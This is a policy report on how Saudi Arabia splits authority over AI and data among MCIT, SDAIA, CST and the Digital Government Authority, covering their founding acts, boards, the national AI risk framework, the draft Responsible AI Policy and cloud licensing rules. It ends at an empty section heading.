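# How Saudi Arabia divides responsibility for AI among MCIT, SDAIA, CST and the Digital Government Authority

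## The four bodies and whom they answer to

Four public bodies in Saudi Arabia share authority over artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) makes policy for the digital economy and seeks investment in it. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) sets the national strategy and the rules for data and AI. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates companies that sell communications and technology services, and the Digital Government Authority (DGA) oversees the digital services that ministries and agencies run. A fifth body, the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA), issues security rules that also apply to AI systems.

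SDAIA is the only one of the four bodies that was set up to work on AI. Before they took up AI, the ministry and CST dealt with telephones and post, and DGA put government paperwork online. The communications minister now appears to lead the ministry, CST and DGA, while the Crown Prince leads SDAIA, which writes the AI rules.

### Orders, decrees, resolutions and statutes

English-language reports call almost any act of the Saudi King a "royal decree", but royal orders and royal decrees are different. A royal order (*amr malaki*) is the King's own act, and its number carries the letter A. The King uses a royal decree (*marsum malaki*), numbered with the letter M, to promulgate a law that the Council of Ministers, the Saudi cabinet, has approved. The cabinet can issue resolutions of its own to set up an authority, rename it or move work from one body to another. The Prime Minister also issues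 orders, for instance to appoint board members.

A separate document, the statute (*tanzim*), sets out an authority's powers and the make-up of its board. The cabinet usually issues it by resolution, as it did for the General Authority for Statistics in 2015. The National Cybersecurity Authority's statute instead rests on a royal order of 2017, and a second royal order amended it in 2021. A statute organises a public body and is not a law in the Saudi sense (*nizam*), but an authority may work under both a statute and a law. CST has its statute and also the Telecommunications Act, and SDAIA supervises the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL).

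### How each body arose

CST is the oldest of the three authorities and grew out of the privatisation of telecommunications. According to CST's own history, telecommunications services passed from the Ministry of Post, Telegraph and Telephone to the new Saudi Telecom Company in the Islamic year 1418 (1997–98). In 2001, Council of Ministers Resolution 74 set up the regulator, then called the Saudi Communications Commission. A week later, Royal Decree M/12 approved the Telecommunications Act and the commission's statute.

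The cabinet has since expanded the commission's remit several times. Resolution 133 of 2003 added information technology and renamed it the Communications and Information Technology Commission (CITC). In 2019 the cabinet added postal regulation. Resolution 235 of November 2022 added space regulation and gave the commission its present name. Saudipedia's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission* (2025), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia, also records a cabinet amendment to the commission's statute in December 2024. The cabinet can change the commission's remit by resolution alone.

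Unlike the other bodies, MCIT is a ministry, so it has no board or chairman, and its minister sits in the cabinet that writes their statutes. It descends from the Ministry of Post, Telegraph and Telephone, which once ran the phone network. A company took over the network, and the commission took over regulation of the market. In 2022 the cabinet also moved supervision of the postal sector from MCIT to the transport ministry. MCIT kept policy, sector promotion and a good deal of technology diplomacy. In February 2026 the minister met Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to discuss innovation policy, AI and the digital economy, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets US OSTP Director to Discuss Tech Cooperation* (2026).

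The King created SDAIA directly, through Royal Order A/471 of 30 August 2019, which Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019) reprints in full. The order tied the authority to the Prime Minister, gave it a board under the Deputy Prime Minister and placed three data and AI bodies beneath it, including the National Data Management Office (NDMO), which writes data governance rules. It did not list SDAIA's powers, leaving those to the cabinet's committee of experts, which had ninety days to prepare the organisational arrangements together with the National Information Center. The center, an existing government data body that came under SDAIA, kept its powers in the meantime. On the same day the King appointed Abdullah Alghamdi, now SDAIA's president, to direct it.

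DGA is the youngest of the four bodies. Its predecessor was Yesser, an e-government programme within MCIT's field. By 2021 the state had more than 1,500 websites offering some 4,000 electronic services, according to Mansur al-Obaid of the Riyadh Chamber of Commerce, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Digital Authority to Augment Investment in Govt Technology*. The cabinet approved a dedicated authority in March 2021, probably on the 9th. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the approval came on a Tuesday, the day the cabinet normally meets, while *Access Alert*, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, dates it to Wednesday 10 March.

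The cabinet's decision instructed MCIT to close Yesser and the National Center for Digital Certification, and DGA took their place, according to Saudipedia's *Digital Government Authority* (2021). DGA became responsible for setting technical standards for government digital projects and supervising the government cloud, the shared computing services on which agencies run their systems. It also contributes to the national digital government strategy. DGA took over work from the ministry's sphere, and the cabinet gave it a separate legal personality and its own finances.

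### The chain of authority

The first clause of SDAIA's founding order connects it directly to the Prime Minister, and the order's text does not mention MCIT. The communications minister appears only in the list of board members that accompanied the order. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) also describes a direct link to the Prime Minister, but Oxford Business Group, a publisher of country reports for investors, wrongly places SDAIA under MCIT. The mistake is easy to make because the minister discusses AI with foreign governments and chairs related bodies.

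The August 2019 order gave SDAIA's chair to the Deputy Prime Minister, who was then Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, serving under King Salman as Prime Minister. A later royal order made the Crown Prince Prime Minister, but he kept the chair, and a 2026 report in Okaz, a Saudi daily, gives him both titles. Read literally, the 2019 order still assigns the chair to the Deputy Prime Minister, so his chairmanship must now rest on a later act or on practice. As Prime Minister, he is also the official to whom SDAIA answers.

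Below him in 2019 sat eight members. Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) gives the list, which took the form of a separate order, number 74167:

- the ministers of interior, finance, commerce and investment, economy and planning, and communications and information technology
- the national security adviser
- the head of general intelligence
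- the head of state security

Four of the eight, counting the interior minister, held security posts. The list must be out of date, because commerce and investment are now separate ministries, but it is good evidence that the government initially saw the authority as a matter of state security at least as much as of economic policy.

CST's reporting line is much simpler. Saudipedia describes the commission as directly under the communications minister, who also chairs its board. CST's *Our Board Members* lists eleven people. Besides the minister and the governor, who is vice chairman, the board has representatives of MCIT and the finance, commerce and investment ministries, one from the Presidency of State Security and one from King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, the national research agency. The other three are from the private sector. Neither SDAIA nor DGA has a seat.

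DGA answers to the Prime Minister, as SDAIA does, but according to Saudipedia the communications minister chairs its board, as at CST. The chairman also nominates DGA's governor. The other board members are the ministers of finance, commerce and human resources; the deputy ministers of interior and communications; the chairman of the Local Content and Government Procurement Authority; the governors of the NCA and DGA; and the president of SDAIA. The board meets at least four times a year.

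The evidence that the minister chairs DGA's board is weaker than the evidence for CST, which publishes its own board membership. It comes from an encyclopedia entry dated October 2021 and later updated with events from 2022 and 2023. Two news reports are consistent with his chairmanship but don't prove it, and neither suggests that someone else holds the post. The minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke to Asharq Al-Awsat on the new authority's behalf when the cabinet approved it. In September 2026 he met Li Junhua, a United Nations under-secretary-general, to discuss partnership in digital government, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24.

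| Body | Founding act | Chair | Answers to | Core task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIT | Descends from the Ministry of Post, Telegraph and Telephone | None (the minister heads it) | Prime Minister, through the cabinet | Digital economy policy and investment |
| CST | Council of Ministers Resolution 74 and Royal Decree M/12, 2001 | Communications minister | Communications minister | Regulating the communications, space and technology market |
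| SDAIA | Royal Order A/471, 30 August 2019 | Crown Prince, who is also Prime Minister | Prime Minister | National strategy and rules for data and AI |
| DGA | Council of Ministers decision, March 2021 | Communications minister | Prime Minister | Regulating digital government |

If the account of DGA's board is still right, the communications minister runs MCIT and chairs the boards of CST and DGA, while at SDAIA he has been one member among several. He could therefore press for a settlement if CST and DGA disagreed about which of them should set the terms for a cloud provider that serves both companies and ministries, though DGA formally reports to the Prime Minister rather than to him.

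A disagreement with SDAIA has no such shortcut. The minister can argue his case on SDAIA's board and SDAIA's president can argue his on DGA's, but neither has authority over the other. The regulators can also talk in the National Regulatory Committee, which CST's governor chairs. Formally, the first person with authority over both sides is the Prime Minister, who also chairs SDAIA. On paper, that gives SDAIA an advantage in any dispute that reaches him, though the formal structure doesn't show how often that happens.

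### The office-holders in 2026

A royal order of 13 August 2026 reconstituted the whole cabinet, but every minister kept his position, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The Council of Ministers Law limits a cabinet's term to four years, after which the King must form it again. Ajel News' *Saudi king issues royal orders reshuffling cabinet, appointing new heads for key authorities* (2026) gives the order's number, A/57, but the word "reshuffling" is inaccurate. Mohammed bin Salman remained Prime Minister, and Alswaha still held the communications ministry in September.

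In the same day's orders, the King replaced Bandar Alkhorayef with Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman as chairman of the Local Content and Government Procurement Authority. If the authority's chairman still has a seat on DGA's board, the prince now holds it.

Alghamdi was still president of SDAIA in August 2026, when Okaz quoted him on the cabinet's approval of a statute for an international AI ethics centre in Riyadh. DGA's governor is Ahmed Alsuwaiyan. He took office in May 2021 under Royal Order A/516, according to the Internet Governance Forum's speaker profile, *H.E. Mr. Ahmed Mohammed Alsuwaiyan*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Strengthen Resilience of Digital Services Against Risks* (2026) reports him speaking as governor in late November.

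CST's governor is Haytham Al-Ohali, though some official pages are out of date, including the commission's list of board members, which still calls him acting governor. The King appointed him governor on 12 February 2026 and relieved him as deputy communications minister, as Argaam's *King Salman issues Royal Orders* reported. CST's *Al-Ohali Expresses Gratitude to the Wise Leadership on the Royal Trust* (2026) confirms the appointment. Until then, he was both acting head of the market regulator and second in command at the communications ministry, whose minister chaired CST and remained chair after the order.

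Saudipedia's *Haytham Al-Ohali* (2023), updated since his appointment, also lists him as a member of DGA's board. The listing may be out of date, because the board reserves a seat for the deputy communications minister, his former job. If he is still a member, CST is represented on DGA's board even though the published list of seats does not include one for it.

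## SDAIA: national rules for data and AI

In December 2019, the cabinet's Resolution 292 settled the powers that SDAIA's founding order had left open and made SDAIA the main authority for data and AI, according to *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

SDAIA defines its role as writing the rules for AI, building it and running it. In its national framework of professional standards, it calls itself the kingdom's competent body for data and AI, and the national reference for regulating, developing and handling them. It also claims primary responsibility for operations, research and innovation in the field.

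Three agencies under SDAIA divide this work. NDMO writes the data rules, the National Information Center operates the state's data infrastructure, and the National Center for AI does research and puts AI into use. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a paper by the advisory firm DGA Group, describes this division. The firm has no connection with the Digital Government Authority. If a ministry wants to build a model on its records, for example, NDMO's policies govern access to them, the information center may already store them, and the AI center may help build the model.

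The information center is older than SDAIA. According to Saudipedia, it used to belong to the Interior Ministry and now stores state data and runs a government cloud. Its past link to the ministry may help explain why the interior minister had a seat on SDAIA's first board.

### The national strategy and the Year of AI

SDAIA's plan for the field is SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020). DGA Group lists its main targets for 2030:

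- a place among the world's top 15 AI nations
- about $20 billion of investment in data and AI
- 20,000 specialists and experts
- 300 start-ups

All of these measure growth and serve Vision 2030, the government's programme for making the economy less dependent on oil. According to Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law*, a legal guide, 66 of the programme's 96 strategic objectives concern data and AI.

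SDAIA has reported fast progress on training. By June 2026, more than 1.56 million Saudis had taken part in its programmes, including about 14,500 specialists and experts, Okaz reported. The 14,500 figure may overstate progress towards the target of 20,000, because it counts people who took SDAIA's training, some of whom may already have been specialists. Most of the 1.56 million came through a scheme called SAMAI, which gave more than a million people a certificate in AI.

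The cabinet named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and the government officially declared it on 10 March. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told Okaz that the decision was a step towards a broad national movement around advanced technology. SDAIA then issued guidelines to align other bodies' activities, the Saudi Press Agency reported. SDAIA also trained 278 government leaders and began a second phase of SAMAI with 11 ministries.

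Between March and July this year, SDAIA issued or consulted on policies for responsible AI, risk management, government data and privacy, along with a draft AI-First Policy for government agencies. DGA Group sees a strategy of speeding up AI adoption while building controls on it, and SDAIA is in charge of much of both.

### Personal data

SDAIA's rules differ widely in legal force, and names such as "policy" and "framework" are a poor guide to which ones are binding.

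| Instrument | Whom it covers | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) | Organisations that process personal data | Law in force |
| Data Monetization Policy | Government bodies and users of their data products | Policy, issued 19 June 2026 |
| General Rules for the Secondary Use of Data | Government bodies and those who request their data | Rules, issued |
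| AI Ethics Principles | Those who design, deploy or use AI | Guidance, 2023 |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Public and private bodies | Guidance, launched 14 July 2026 |
| Responsible AI Policy | Public, private and non-profit bodies, and individuals | Draft, with no reported adoption |

The PDPL is the only law in the table. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* lists it among the regulatory tools SDAIA has developed, but SDAIA can only supervise a law, not enact one. The law matters for AI because many AI systems are trained on or process personal data, and because it lets SDAIA punish violations, which its AI guidance does not.

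SDAIA has used that power, announcing fines and warnings for a number of organisations in June 2026. According to Akhbaar24, the main violations were direct marketing without consent, failure to report data leaks within 72 hours and failure to appoint a data protection officer. None of these is specific to AI. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad reported that the decisions came from committees within SDAIA that examine violations and impose the penalties in the law, so SDAIA both supervises the law and decides cases under it.

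SDAIA also wants private firms to do some of the checking of compliance with the PDPL. Early in 2026 it issued licensing and accreditation rules under the law. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Issues Rules Governing Personal Data Protection Licensing, Accreditation*, the rules encourage organisations to adopt compliant practices, including safeguards when they send personal data abroad.

In the summer SDAIA published three drafts of the detailed standards for consultation, with comments due by 6 August. Under the drafts, a licensed certifier could certify that an organisation complies with the PDPL after checking its documented controls and its data protection officer. Certifiers would need a local establishment, enough capital and suitable staff, and auditors would have to keep their data in the kingdom. Outside firms could check far more organisations than SDAIA's staff could, though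 SDAIA would license those firms.

### Government data

The rules on government data apply mainly to ministries and agencies. They start with classifying data by sensitivity, because an agency has to know how sensitive a record is before it can decide who may see it. An unofficial website on Vision 2030, which is a weak source, lists classification as one of NDMO's policy areas, alongside data sharing, open data and freedom of information. The site also points out that any mistake in classifying data carries over into the digital systems that use it.

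SDAIA's data-sharing policy aims to make data exchange secure and ethical and to improve decisions and innovation across sectors, according to *Data Sharing Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Under a draft policy that Okaz reported on in December 2025, a government body that wants another agency's data must follow the state's sharing controls, while a company or other outsider must sign a data-sharing agreement.

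SDAIA's General Rules for the Secondary Use of Data set out how to request and share data for research, development, innovation and other public purposes, according to Fast Company Middle East's *SDAIA issues new rules to regulate secondary use of data*. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one for which an agency collected it, such as studying a disease with records a hospital made to treat patients. Arabian Business adds that SDAIA wants the rules to encourage agencies to share more data. The rules could give AI developers a lawful route to data that agencies would otherwise keep to themselves.

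The Data Monetization Policy, which SDAIA issued on 19 June 2026, lets agencies sell products and services built on data, but not the raw data itself. An agency could presumably charge for a traffic forecast but not for the underlying sensor records. Private firms may use the products only for licensed and approved purposes. The rules on privacy, freedom of information and sharing between agencies still apply.

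The draft that Okaz reported in December appears to be an earlier version of this policy. It treated government data as a national asset and let agencies keep the intellectual property in any product they developed. That gives agencies a financial reason to make their data useful, but also a reason to hold back data they might otherwise publish for free. The ban on selling raw data doesn't remove that second incentive.

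### Guidance on AI

Saudi Arabia had no law specific to AI in spring 2026 and had announced no plan to enact one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The draft Global AI Hub Law of 2025, despite its name, concerned foreign data hosted in the kingdom. SDAIA has relied on guidance instead. Its senior adviser on AI governance, Abdulrahman al-Habib, told the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that there were more than 12 tools for regulating AI and promoting its responsible use.

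SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles of September 2023 are the foundation of its AI rules. The seven principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the document also names SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority and says that organisations that adopt the principles should appoint people to AI ethics roles.

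Organisations can choose to assess themselves and register with SDAIA, and those that register can earn badges for their level of compliance, according to the legal news site LegalcommunityMENA. SDAIA also certifies AI service providers for a year at a time, at one of five levels, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Spearheads Saudi Arabia's AI Transformation and Ethical Innovation*. These schemes reward good conduct through reputation but do little to enforce it, since a company that ignores them only misses out on a badge.

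The National AI Risk Management Framework is more practical. SDAIA launched it on 14 July 2026 for government and private bodies, as Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported that day. Gowling WLG dates it to April, perhaps from a date on the document. Akhbaar24 describes it as a guidance reference, and DGA Group calls it non-binding.

The method has four phases, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*. Gowling WLG counts five because it treats identifying and assessing risks as separate steps.

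1. **Context and scope.** The organisation describes the system, its permitted uses, its data and the points at which a person must check its work.
2. **Identification and assessment.** It lists the risks and scores each one.
3. **Treatment.** It avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk, and then decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system.
4. **Monitoring and review.** It watches for errors and changes in performance, handles incidents and updates its list of risks.

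Gowling WLG lists the seven risk categories as bias and discrimination; privacy and security; misinformation; harmful use; human–machine interaction, such as over-reliance; social, economic and environmental effects; and the system's safety and limitations. Okaz gives a different set of seven, with separate categories for cybersecurity and transparency. Gowling WLG's list is probably closer to the document, since it is more detailed and nearly matches the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024.

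The organisation scores a risk by rating its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% a year, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50% and 4 means 50% or more. Impact ranges from low to catastrophic, and the top rating covers harms such as threats to public safety or large leaks of sensitive data. A score of 1–2 is low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic.

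This scoring method is easy to use, but it handles rare disasters badly. A catastrophic harm with a likelihood below 1% a year scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is a medium risk. A trivial harm that is almost certain to happen also scores 4, so an organisation that looked only at the score could easily give both the same attention. Only a catastrophe with at least an even chance of happening within a year reaches the top band. The framework's definition of risk includes uncertainty about how a model will behave, but the score does not.

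The framework's worked example is a much milder case, in which a government agency uses a large language model to help staff draft internal reports, with no sensitive data and a person checking every output. It lists eight risks, all rated medium.

SDAIA has since promoted the method at a forum in Riyadh for more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Gowling WLG and DGA Group both expect the method to influence later binding rules. The two firms sell compliance advice, but the draft Responsible AI Policy suggests they are right.

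### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA opened a consultation on this draft policy on 3 April 2026. The policy would give SDAIA real power over AI products for the first time. It covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom, according to *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

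SDAIA would classify AI systems as critical, high, limited or minimal risk and publish the results in a register. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider would have to submit safety reports and technical test results for SDAIA to accredit. These tiers apply to whole systems, whereas the risk framework scores individual risks, so an organisation could not simply use its framework score to determine a system's tier.

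Private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would also have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificates every year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. Developers would have to build in privacy, transparency and safety from the start and embed watermarks, according to another Digital Policy Alert entry. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) also describes audits for high-risk systems, ethics labels that show how well a provider complies, and a regulatory sandbox where developers could test systems in a controlled setting and have them certified.

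SDAIA would enforce these rules itself. It could suspend critical-risk and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that break the rules. Large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors would have to comply first.

The consultation probably closed on 3 May. Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership, which was writing on 29 April, both give that date. DGA Group says the consultation ran from April to June, so SDAIA may have extended it, but the other two sources do not mention an extension.

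SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy. OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), a database entry on the Saudi draft, still listed it as "proposed or under development" on 8 September 2026, and no report of its adoption has followed. The entry also calls the policy binding and describes early results, which is confusing for a draft. "Binding" must refer to the policy's status once adopted, and even then the OECD expects supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms to make it more enforceable.

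The policy's legal basis could also be a problem. The government can tell its own agencies to follow a policy, but a private company that SDAIA ordered to withdraw a product might ask which law allowed the order. SDAIA could cite Resolution 292, although a cabinet resolution is not a law in the Saudi sense. If the government wants to impose heavy penalties on private firms, it may need to give the final policy firmer legal backing, like the PDPL's.

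### Regulator, promoter and operator

SDAIA has a conflict of interest because it writes the rules for AI, has growth targets to meet and runs some of the state's most important digital systems. These systems include Tawakkalna, a government app, and Nafath, the national sign-in service, according to *Saudi Authority for Data and Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. SDAIA may hesitate to block a product that would bring investment, and it may regulate its own apps too leniently.

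This matters most today for personal data. SDAIA is responsible for the Tawakkalna app, and if the app leaked users' data, SDAIA's committees would also judge whether the leak broke the law. The draft Responsible AI Policy would extend the problem to AI, because SDAIA would have to report serious incidents in its own systems to itself. The policy would require government bodies to notify SDAIA immediately of serious incidents and to shut systems down as far as necessary to limit the harm, according to another Digital Policy Alert entry.

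Saudi Arabia has combined the roles of operator and regulator for AI, although it separated them in telecommunications to deal with a similar conflict.

There is a reasonable case for having one authority both run the systems and write the rules. People who run large systems learn how they fail, and are likely to write more practical rules than people who have only read about them. Specialists are scarce, as the target of 20,000 suggests, and splitting them among several agencies could leave each one short. A single authority can also design the rules for sharing data together with the systems that carry it. Alghamdi told reporters in September 2026 that governance was meant to keep pace with innovation and preserve the human role, not to slow innovation down, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

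These arguments work well for guidance, because an agency that wants help with a risk assessment benefits from an experienced adviser and can ignore advice that seems self-serving. They are much weaker for fines, suspensions and bans, where the penalised organisation needs to know that SDAIA would treat its own systems the same way. There is no public evidence that SDAIA has favoured its own systems, but the structure would make this hard to detect.

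The simplest remedy would be to let another body investigate SDAIA's own systems without changing the rest of SDAIA's mandate. The National Cybersecurity Authority already provides part of that check through its security rules, but it does not decide whether SDAIA has used personal data lawfully or whether its AI systems are fair.

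## MCIT and CST: investment, computing infrastructure and licences

MCIT and CST have more say than SDAIA over who builds the data centres that AI runs in and who sells computing from them. MCIT looks for investors and helps them get land and permits. CST registers the companies that sell cloud and data centre services.

The cabinet preserved this role when it settled SDAIA's powers in December 2019. Article 7 of Resolution 292 confirmed that MCIT and the commission would keep regulating information technology under their existing powers, according to the *Data Center Regulation*, which the commission issued under its former name, CITC.

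MCIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines information technology as software, systems, networks and the processes that collect, store or analyse data, but not the data itself. By that definition, MCIT's field includes the servers that store a hospital's patient records and the software that analyses them, but not the records. AI doesn't fit this division well, because a trained model is software that developers make from data. As software, it would seem to fall under MCIT and CST, but SDAIA claims authority over AI as a whole.

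MCIT and SDAIA both run national AI training programmes, so Saudipedia's *Ministry of Communications and Information Technology* goes too far when it states that the ministry's work does not overlap with any other body's.

### Policy and investment

MCIT writes policy for the whole sector. According to its description of its departments, the legal department supervises the drafting of policies and legislation, and the infrastructure department makes policy and attracts investment. For example, MCIT's Cloud First Policy directs government bodies to consider cloud services when making new IT investments. Digital Watch's *Cloud First Policy of Saudi Arabia* describes the National Information Center as the policy's main cloud provider for government data. The center is now part of SDAIA, so MCIT's policy directs agencies to a provider within SDAIA.

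MCIT mostly encourages others to invest. The incentives it lists for data centres are help with permits and licences, more than 350,000 square metres of land, and four technology zones for investors. National data centre capacity reached 440 megawatts by the end of 2025, above the target of 400. Alswaha, the communications minister, said in February 2026 that capacity had grown from less than 80 megawatts, according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026).

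In September, Alswaha told an audience in Silicon Valley that the kingdom would develop over 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, as Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reported. That is about 32 times the capacity at the end of 2025. CST's governor gave a much lower figure of more than 6 gigawatts by 2030 at the 2026 session of the International Telecommunication Union's council, according to Okaz (2026). The two figures may cover different periods, but even the lower one would require capacity to grow almost fourteenfold in five years.

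MCIT puts local and foreign technology investment in 2025 at 21.7 billion riyals (about $5.8 billion). It also reported nearly $15 billion of announcements, investments and agreements over four days in 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference it co-organises. Because the LEAP total includes announcements, some of that money may never be spent.

The ministry also conducts diplomacy on AI. In the annual report's foreword, Alswaha calls a 2025 AI agreement with the United States historic and credits it to the Crown Prince's leadership. In November 2026 he met Bulgaria's innovation minister to discuss AI and training, according to MCIT.

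### Skills and start-ups

MCIT worked with the education authorities to make AI a compulsory subject in general education, and more than 30 universities have made it a compulsory course. The ministry's other programmes range from short awareness courses to placements at foreign technology companies. In June 2026 it announced a tour of ten regions with Google Cloud to offer training in AI and cloud computing.

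Some of this work closely resembles SDAIA's. MCIT reports that more than 17,000 people worked in data and AI in 2025, and SDAIA's count of trained specialists could include many of them.

Start-up support is more clearly the ministry's responsibility. Its Center for Digital Entrepreneurship (CODE) supported 847 start-ups and early digital products in 2025. In November 2026 the center launched CODE AI Catalyst, a four-month programme that aims to take 280 AI ventures from a basic working product to the market. The programme offers mentors, technical help and introductions to investors.

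### The agreement with HUMAIN

HUMAIN is an AI company that belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and is not part of MCIT. On 1 September 2026, during LEAP, MCIT and HUMAIN signed a partnership agreement on AI infrastructure. Bassam Albassam, head of the ministry's Cloud Computing and AI Enablement Office, signed for MCIT, and chief executive Tareq Amin signed for HUMAIN, according to MCIT (2026).

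MCIT and HUMAIN agreed to look for partners and investment opportunities, prepare studies of AI infrastructure and develop products for government bodies. According to the ministry's announcement, they share most of these tasks. In practice, MCIT can probably contribute most by getting other government bodies to remove obstacles to data centres, while HUMAIN brings technical staff and its training academy. The announcement mentions no sum of money or amount of computing capacity.

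HUMAIN has made its larger plans with other state institutions. At the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos, it signed a framework agreement with the National Infrastructure Fund for up to $1.2 billion (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN, Infra announce $1.2bn AI projects funding plan*, 2026). The money would help HUMAIN develop up to 250 megawatts of data centres, equal to more than half of national capacity at the end of 2025, but the financing terms are not binding. HUMAIN also deals directly with other regulators, and signed an agreement with the Insurance Authority (2026) on insurers' use of AI the day before the MCIT agreement.

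The sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, the infrastructure fund may lend to it, and MCIT helps it deal with the rest of the government. This is a sensible way to get data centres built quickly, but it could put CST in an awkward position. If a private cloud company complained that HUMAIN was getting better treatment, the complaint would go to CST, whose chairman is also the minister in charge of MCIT, HUMAIN's partner. The agreement is also meant to help develop the sector's regulatory environment, which gives HUMAIN a chance to influence the rules for its own market.

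### CST's powers under the 2022 law

CST works under the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law. The cabinet approved the law in Resolution 592, and a royal decree enacted it a day later, according to CST's *Telecommunication and Information Technology Act*. The decree, M/106, is dated 1 June 2022 in the official translation, the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2022). The law took effect on 7 December 2022, according to Clyde & Co's *New telecommunications & information technology law in Saudi Arabia* (2022).

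The new law extended regulation beyond telephone networks to digital infrastructure and emerging technologies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Bolsters Digital Infrastructure with New Communications, IT Law* (2022), published when the cabinet approved the law. Companies need a licence to offer telecommunications to the public, provide infrastructure for public networks, use radio frequencies or phone numbers, or register Saudi domain names. CST's board can also require a licence or registration for some other technology services, such as digital content platforms, according to the telecommunications industry magazine SAMENA Trends (2023).

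AI is not among those licensed activities. A company that sells a chatbot would not need a CST licence just because the product uses AI, though it might need one if it also ran a network or a content platform. The board could perhaps use its discretion to extend licensing to some AI services in future.

CST has strong powers to investigate. Under the law's implementing regulations (MCIT, 2024), CST can require a service provider or anyone else to hand over data and documents it considers necessary for enforcement. The provider must bear the cost. SDAIA's AI guidance gives it no comparable power.

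### How cloud and data centre companies come under CST

CST regulates cloud computing mainly through the fourth version of its *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations*, which CST says has been in force since 10 October 2023. The regulations set out the rights and duties of providers and customers. Their stated aims are more investment, stronger competition and better service.

According to Huawei Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about the Saudi Arabia Class C License*, a vendor's help page, a provider must register if it directly or effectively controls a data centre or other critical cloud infrastructure and uses it to sell cloud services. Chambers and Partners' *TMT 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a broader duty on every provider with customers in the kingdom. Huawei Cloud's page is probably closer to the current rule, because it cites the current regulations, while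 the legal guide still refers to the framework they replaced.

A provider's registration class determines which data it may handle. For example, a Class C provider can serve individuals, companies and non-profit organisations and handle public government data, according to CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*.

Companies that do not yet meet the basic requirements can register temporarily in a "qualifying category" while they work towards them. CST can exempt a company from that category's requirements, and gives very large data centre projects as an example. The exemption may suit AI companies, which often need to build on a very large scale before they have many customers.

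The regulations also bar registered providers and their customers from moving government agencies' data out of the kingdom unless a law or regulation expressly allows it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations including data localisation requirements*. CST thus controls one use of government data, even though SDAIA writes most of the rules for that data.

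Data centre services have separate regulations. Saudi law governs contracts between providers and customers, and Saudi courts have jurisdiction over disputes that the parties cannot settle within 30 days. In *Dawn of the Data Centres*, the law firm Al Tamimi & Company considers it unclear whether the parties can choose another country's law instead. The firm also says that CST can fine a company that breaks the regulations, or suspend or revoke its registration.

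If a foreign company wanted to build a data centre near Riyadh and rent out AI chips, MCIT could help it find land and obtain permits. The company would then register with CST and apply the National Cybersecurity Authority's security controls for cloud services. If its machines handled customers' personal data, it would also answer to SDAIA under the PDPL.

### The 2024 amendment of CST's statute

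The cabinet amended CST's statute on 24 December 2024, as Argaam's *Cabinet approves amendments to CST regulation* (2024) reported the same day. Mohammed Al-Tamimi, then CST's governor, said the new version covered regulatory and technical requirements for digital infrastructure. He also said it would encourage companies to adopt emerging digital technologies and encourage proposals for national and sectoral policies, according to CST's *Al-Swaha and Al-Tamimi express their gratitude to the leadership*.

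Neither the announcement nor Argaam's report quotes the amended clauses, so it is unclear whether the cabinet gave CST new powers or only wrote down work that CST was already doing. If CST can now propose national policy, it has moved closer to MCIT's role. The phrase "emerging digital technologies" is also broad enough to include AI, which would give CST a formal reason to promote AI among the companies it regulates.

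### The draft Global AI Hub Law

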